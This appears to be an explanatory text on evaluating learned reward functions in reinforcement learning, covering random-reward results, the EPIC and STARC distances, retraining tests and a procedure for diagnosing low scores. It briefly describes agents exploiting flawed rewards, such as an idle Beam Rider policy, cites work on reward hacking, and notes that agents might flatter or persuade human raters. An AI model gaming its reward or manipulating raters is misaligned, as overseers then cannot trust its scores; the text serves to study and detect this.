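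In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's gain to the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits the size of each update in a way that favours responses the model already tends to write. Qwen often solved problems by writing program code, which usually led it to correct answers, and the training made it do this more often.

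In reply, two groups questioned how much the model really improved. Chandak and colleagues argued that several studies of this kind had underestimated how well the models did before training, for instance because the test prompts or answer formats didn't suit them. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete many of the test's problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. Either way, a higher score after training is weak evidence that a reward is correct unless a random reward doesn't produce the same gain.

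### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because it also counts harmless differences in scale and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues deal with this in two steps, which they call EPIC. They first bring each reward R into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

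Here s is the state before an action a and s′ the state after it, while S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. The formula adds the average reward for leaving the new state and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. If shaping has raised the reward for entering a state, it has lowered the rewards for leaving it, so the two changes cancel. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and the distance is

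$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

A small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward. The limit is very loose, since it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 when the discount factor is 0.99. EPIC also samples states independently, so it evaluates the learned reward on transitions that can't occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on these transitions because they are so unlike its training data.

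*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses information about how the environment works. One version of the method replaces each reward with the advantages of all actions under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Shaping changes the value of a state but not these advantages. The method then scales the two rewards' advantages to the same overall size and measures the distance between them, from 0 to 2.

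This is easy to do for the column of five squares with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the advantage of moving down for a coin-tossing agent. Moving up always has the same advantage with the opposite sign.

| Learned reward | From the upper middle square | From the centre | From just above the goal | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Twice the true reward, plus shaping | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0 |
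| 0.1 too high for every move | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 too high for every move | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Reward on the top square | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.17 | 1.93 |

An error of 0.2 keeps the agent from finishing, but an error of 0.1 is too small to do so. The distance for the 0.1 error is still well above zero because the learned reward puts some policies that are worse than the best one in the wrong order. Their order matters if training stops before the agent finds the best policy.

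Skalse and colleagues prove that distances of this kind bound the worst-case loss from above and below, up to constant factors. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC gives no such guarantee when loss is measured relative to the range of possible returns. In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for their method and 0.78 for EPIC. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, although the method still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

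### Training a new agent

Gleave and colleagues also trained new agents on several learned rewards in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. They measured each reward's EPIC distance on a mixture of random and expert movement. Returns are negative, and an agent trained on the true reward got −5.2.

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance | Return of a new agent | Return of the policy trained alongside |
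|---|---|---|---|
| From exact rewards | 0.03 | −5.5 | none |
| From comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | none |
| From demonstrations, scoring states | 0.40 | −27.3 | −5.4 |
| From demonstrations, scoring states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −5.1 |

The two methods that learn from demonstrations train a policy and a reward together. Their policies did about as well as an agent with the true reward, but the learned rewards were useless for training any other agent. Apparently, the rewards were reasonable along the paths those policies took but wrong on the paths an untrained agent tries first.

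Distances have the same weakness if they are measured on the wrong behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was practically zero when measured on expert movement alone, but 0.40 when measured on the mixture. A new agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

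In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested rewards learned from comparisons mainly by retraining, which means using the learned reward to train new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better and the new agents worse. They hypothesise that the well-practised agent's clips nearly all showed good running, so the reward model had few comparisons involving the clumsy movements with which every new agent starts. They saw no significant effect of this kind in small worlds.

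In one of those small worlds, the agent was rewarded for staying in the inner of two rooms. McKinney and colleagues calculated the new policy directly, so a poor result could only come from the reward. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original agent and almost as many did much worse. Averaging five reward models removed the bad cases but barely affected the original agent. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave squares there a very high reward by accident. Averaging reduced these accidental rewards.

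A reward can also pass the test once and still be wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to correct hand-written rewards. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood sugar control and a pandemic. But in the blood sugar task, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the original one.

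Another test takes less compute because it needs no new training. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) generated 100,000 or more reward functions that fit a ranking of 12 recorded games, then scored finished policies under all of them. In the shooting game *Beam Rider*, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that played. The idle policy's true score was zero, but it survived until the emulator stopped, and most of the reward functions gave it a little for every step. The plausible reward functions disagreed widely about the idle policy, however, and at the fifth percentile its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the policy that played.

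Disagreement of this kind is a sign of missing information, and not always of bad behaviour. In *Breakout*, a policy that scored 401 points had a fifth percentile of −370, because no recorded game had scored more than 32. The fifth percentile for doing nothing was 1. After Brown and colleagues added one game from each policy to the ranking, the figure for the high-scoring policy rose to 289 and the figure for doing nothing fell to −13.5.

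### Diagnosing a low score

Suppose an agent trained on human comparisons scores 2,000 in a game where a good player scores 20,000. The game's score is known to the experimenters but hidden from the agent. They could proceed as follows:

1. Check the reward model's loss on comparisons that it did not train on, allowing for ties.
2. Use the reward model to score recordings of the good player. If the player's predicted return is higher than the agent's, the agent has failed to maximise the predicted reward. If it is lower, the reward model prefers the worse behaviour.
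3. Train the same algorithm on the true reward.
4. Train it on a reward learned from synthetic labels, with as many comparisons as people gave.
5. Repeat this with random errors at the rate observed in people.

If only one thing is wrong, the results should look like this:

| Cause | Whose predicted return is higher? | Score with the true reward | Score with synthetic labels | Score with synthetic labels and errors |
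|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model fits poorly | Either | High | Low | Low |
| Nobody judged the relevant behaviour | Usually the agent's | High | Low | Low |
| The agent doesn't maximise the reward | The player's | Usually low | Usually low | Usually low |
| Raters make random mistakes | Either | High | High | Low |
| Raters want something else | Usually the agent's | High | High | High |

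Poor fit and missing coverage lead to similar scores, but the reward model's loss on new comparisons distinguishes them. If the model accurately predicts comparisons similar to its training data but fails on clips of the agent's latest behaviour, the problem is coverage, and more comparisons of that behaviour should help. The entries for an agent that doesn't maximise its reward include "usually" because a learned reward can be easier or harder to train on than the true one. If training succeeds with the true reward but fails with the learned one, and the good player still has the higher predicted return, the learned reward may be correct but too flat for the agent to learn from. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times, since a single failure may be bad luck.

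*Pong* fits the last row fairly well because synthetic labels worked, random errors had little effect, and the raters cared about hitting the ball. *Montezuma's Revenge* fits no single row because it had three problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the others. The agent fell far short of the expert even with the true reward, random errors made it perform worse, and the raters disliked deaths that the game doesn't penalise.

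The synthetic oracle makes this diagnosis possible, but it leaves out much of what makes people hard to learn from. It always applies the same reward, adds it up exactly as the preference model assumes, and ignores what might happen after the clip ends. It never finds a clip confusing, and the agent can't flatter or persuade it. Adding random errors to its labels doesn't reproduce these effects, because people's mistakes tend to occur on the same kinds of clip and in the same direction. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but makes a reward model more confident in a shared mistake.

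Using an oracle based on the game's score also means deciding in advance what counts as correct. By that standard, raters who penalise deaths in *Montezuma's Revenge* are wrong. But if they really want a character that stays alive, a reward model that penalises deaths is correct and shouldn't be judged by the score. In ordinary use, developers have no such score. They can ask other people to judge the finished agent, preferably over longer stretches than the original raters saw, but those people may overlook the same problems.
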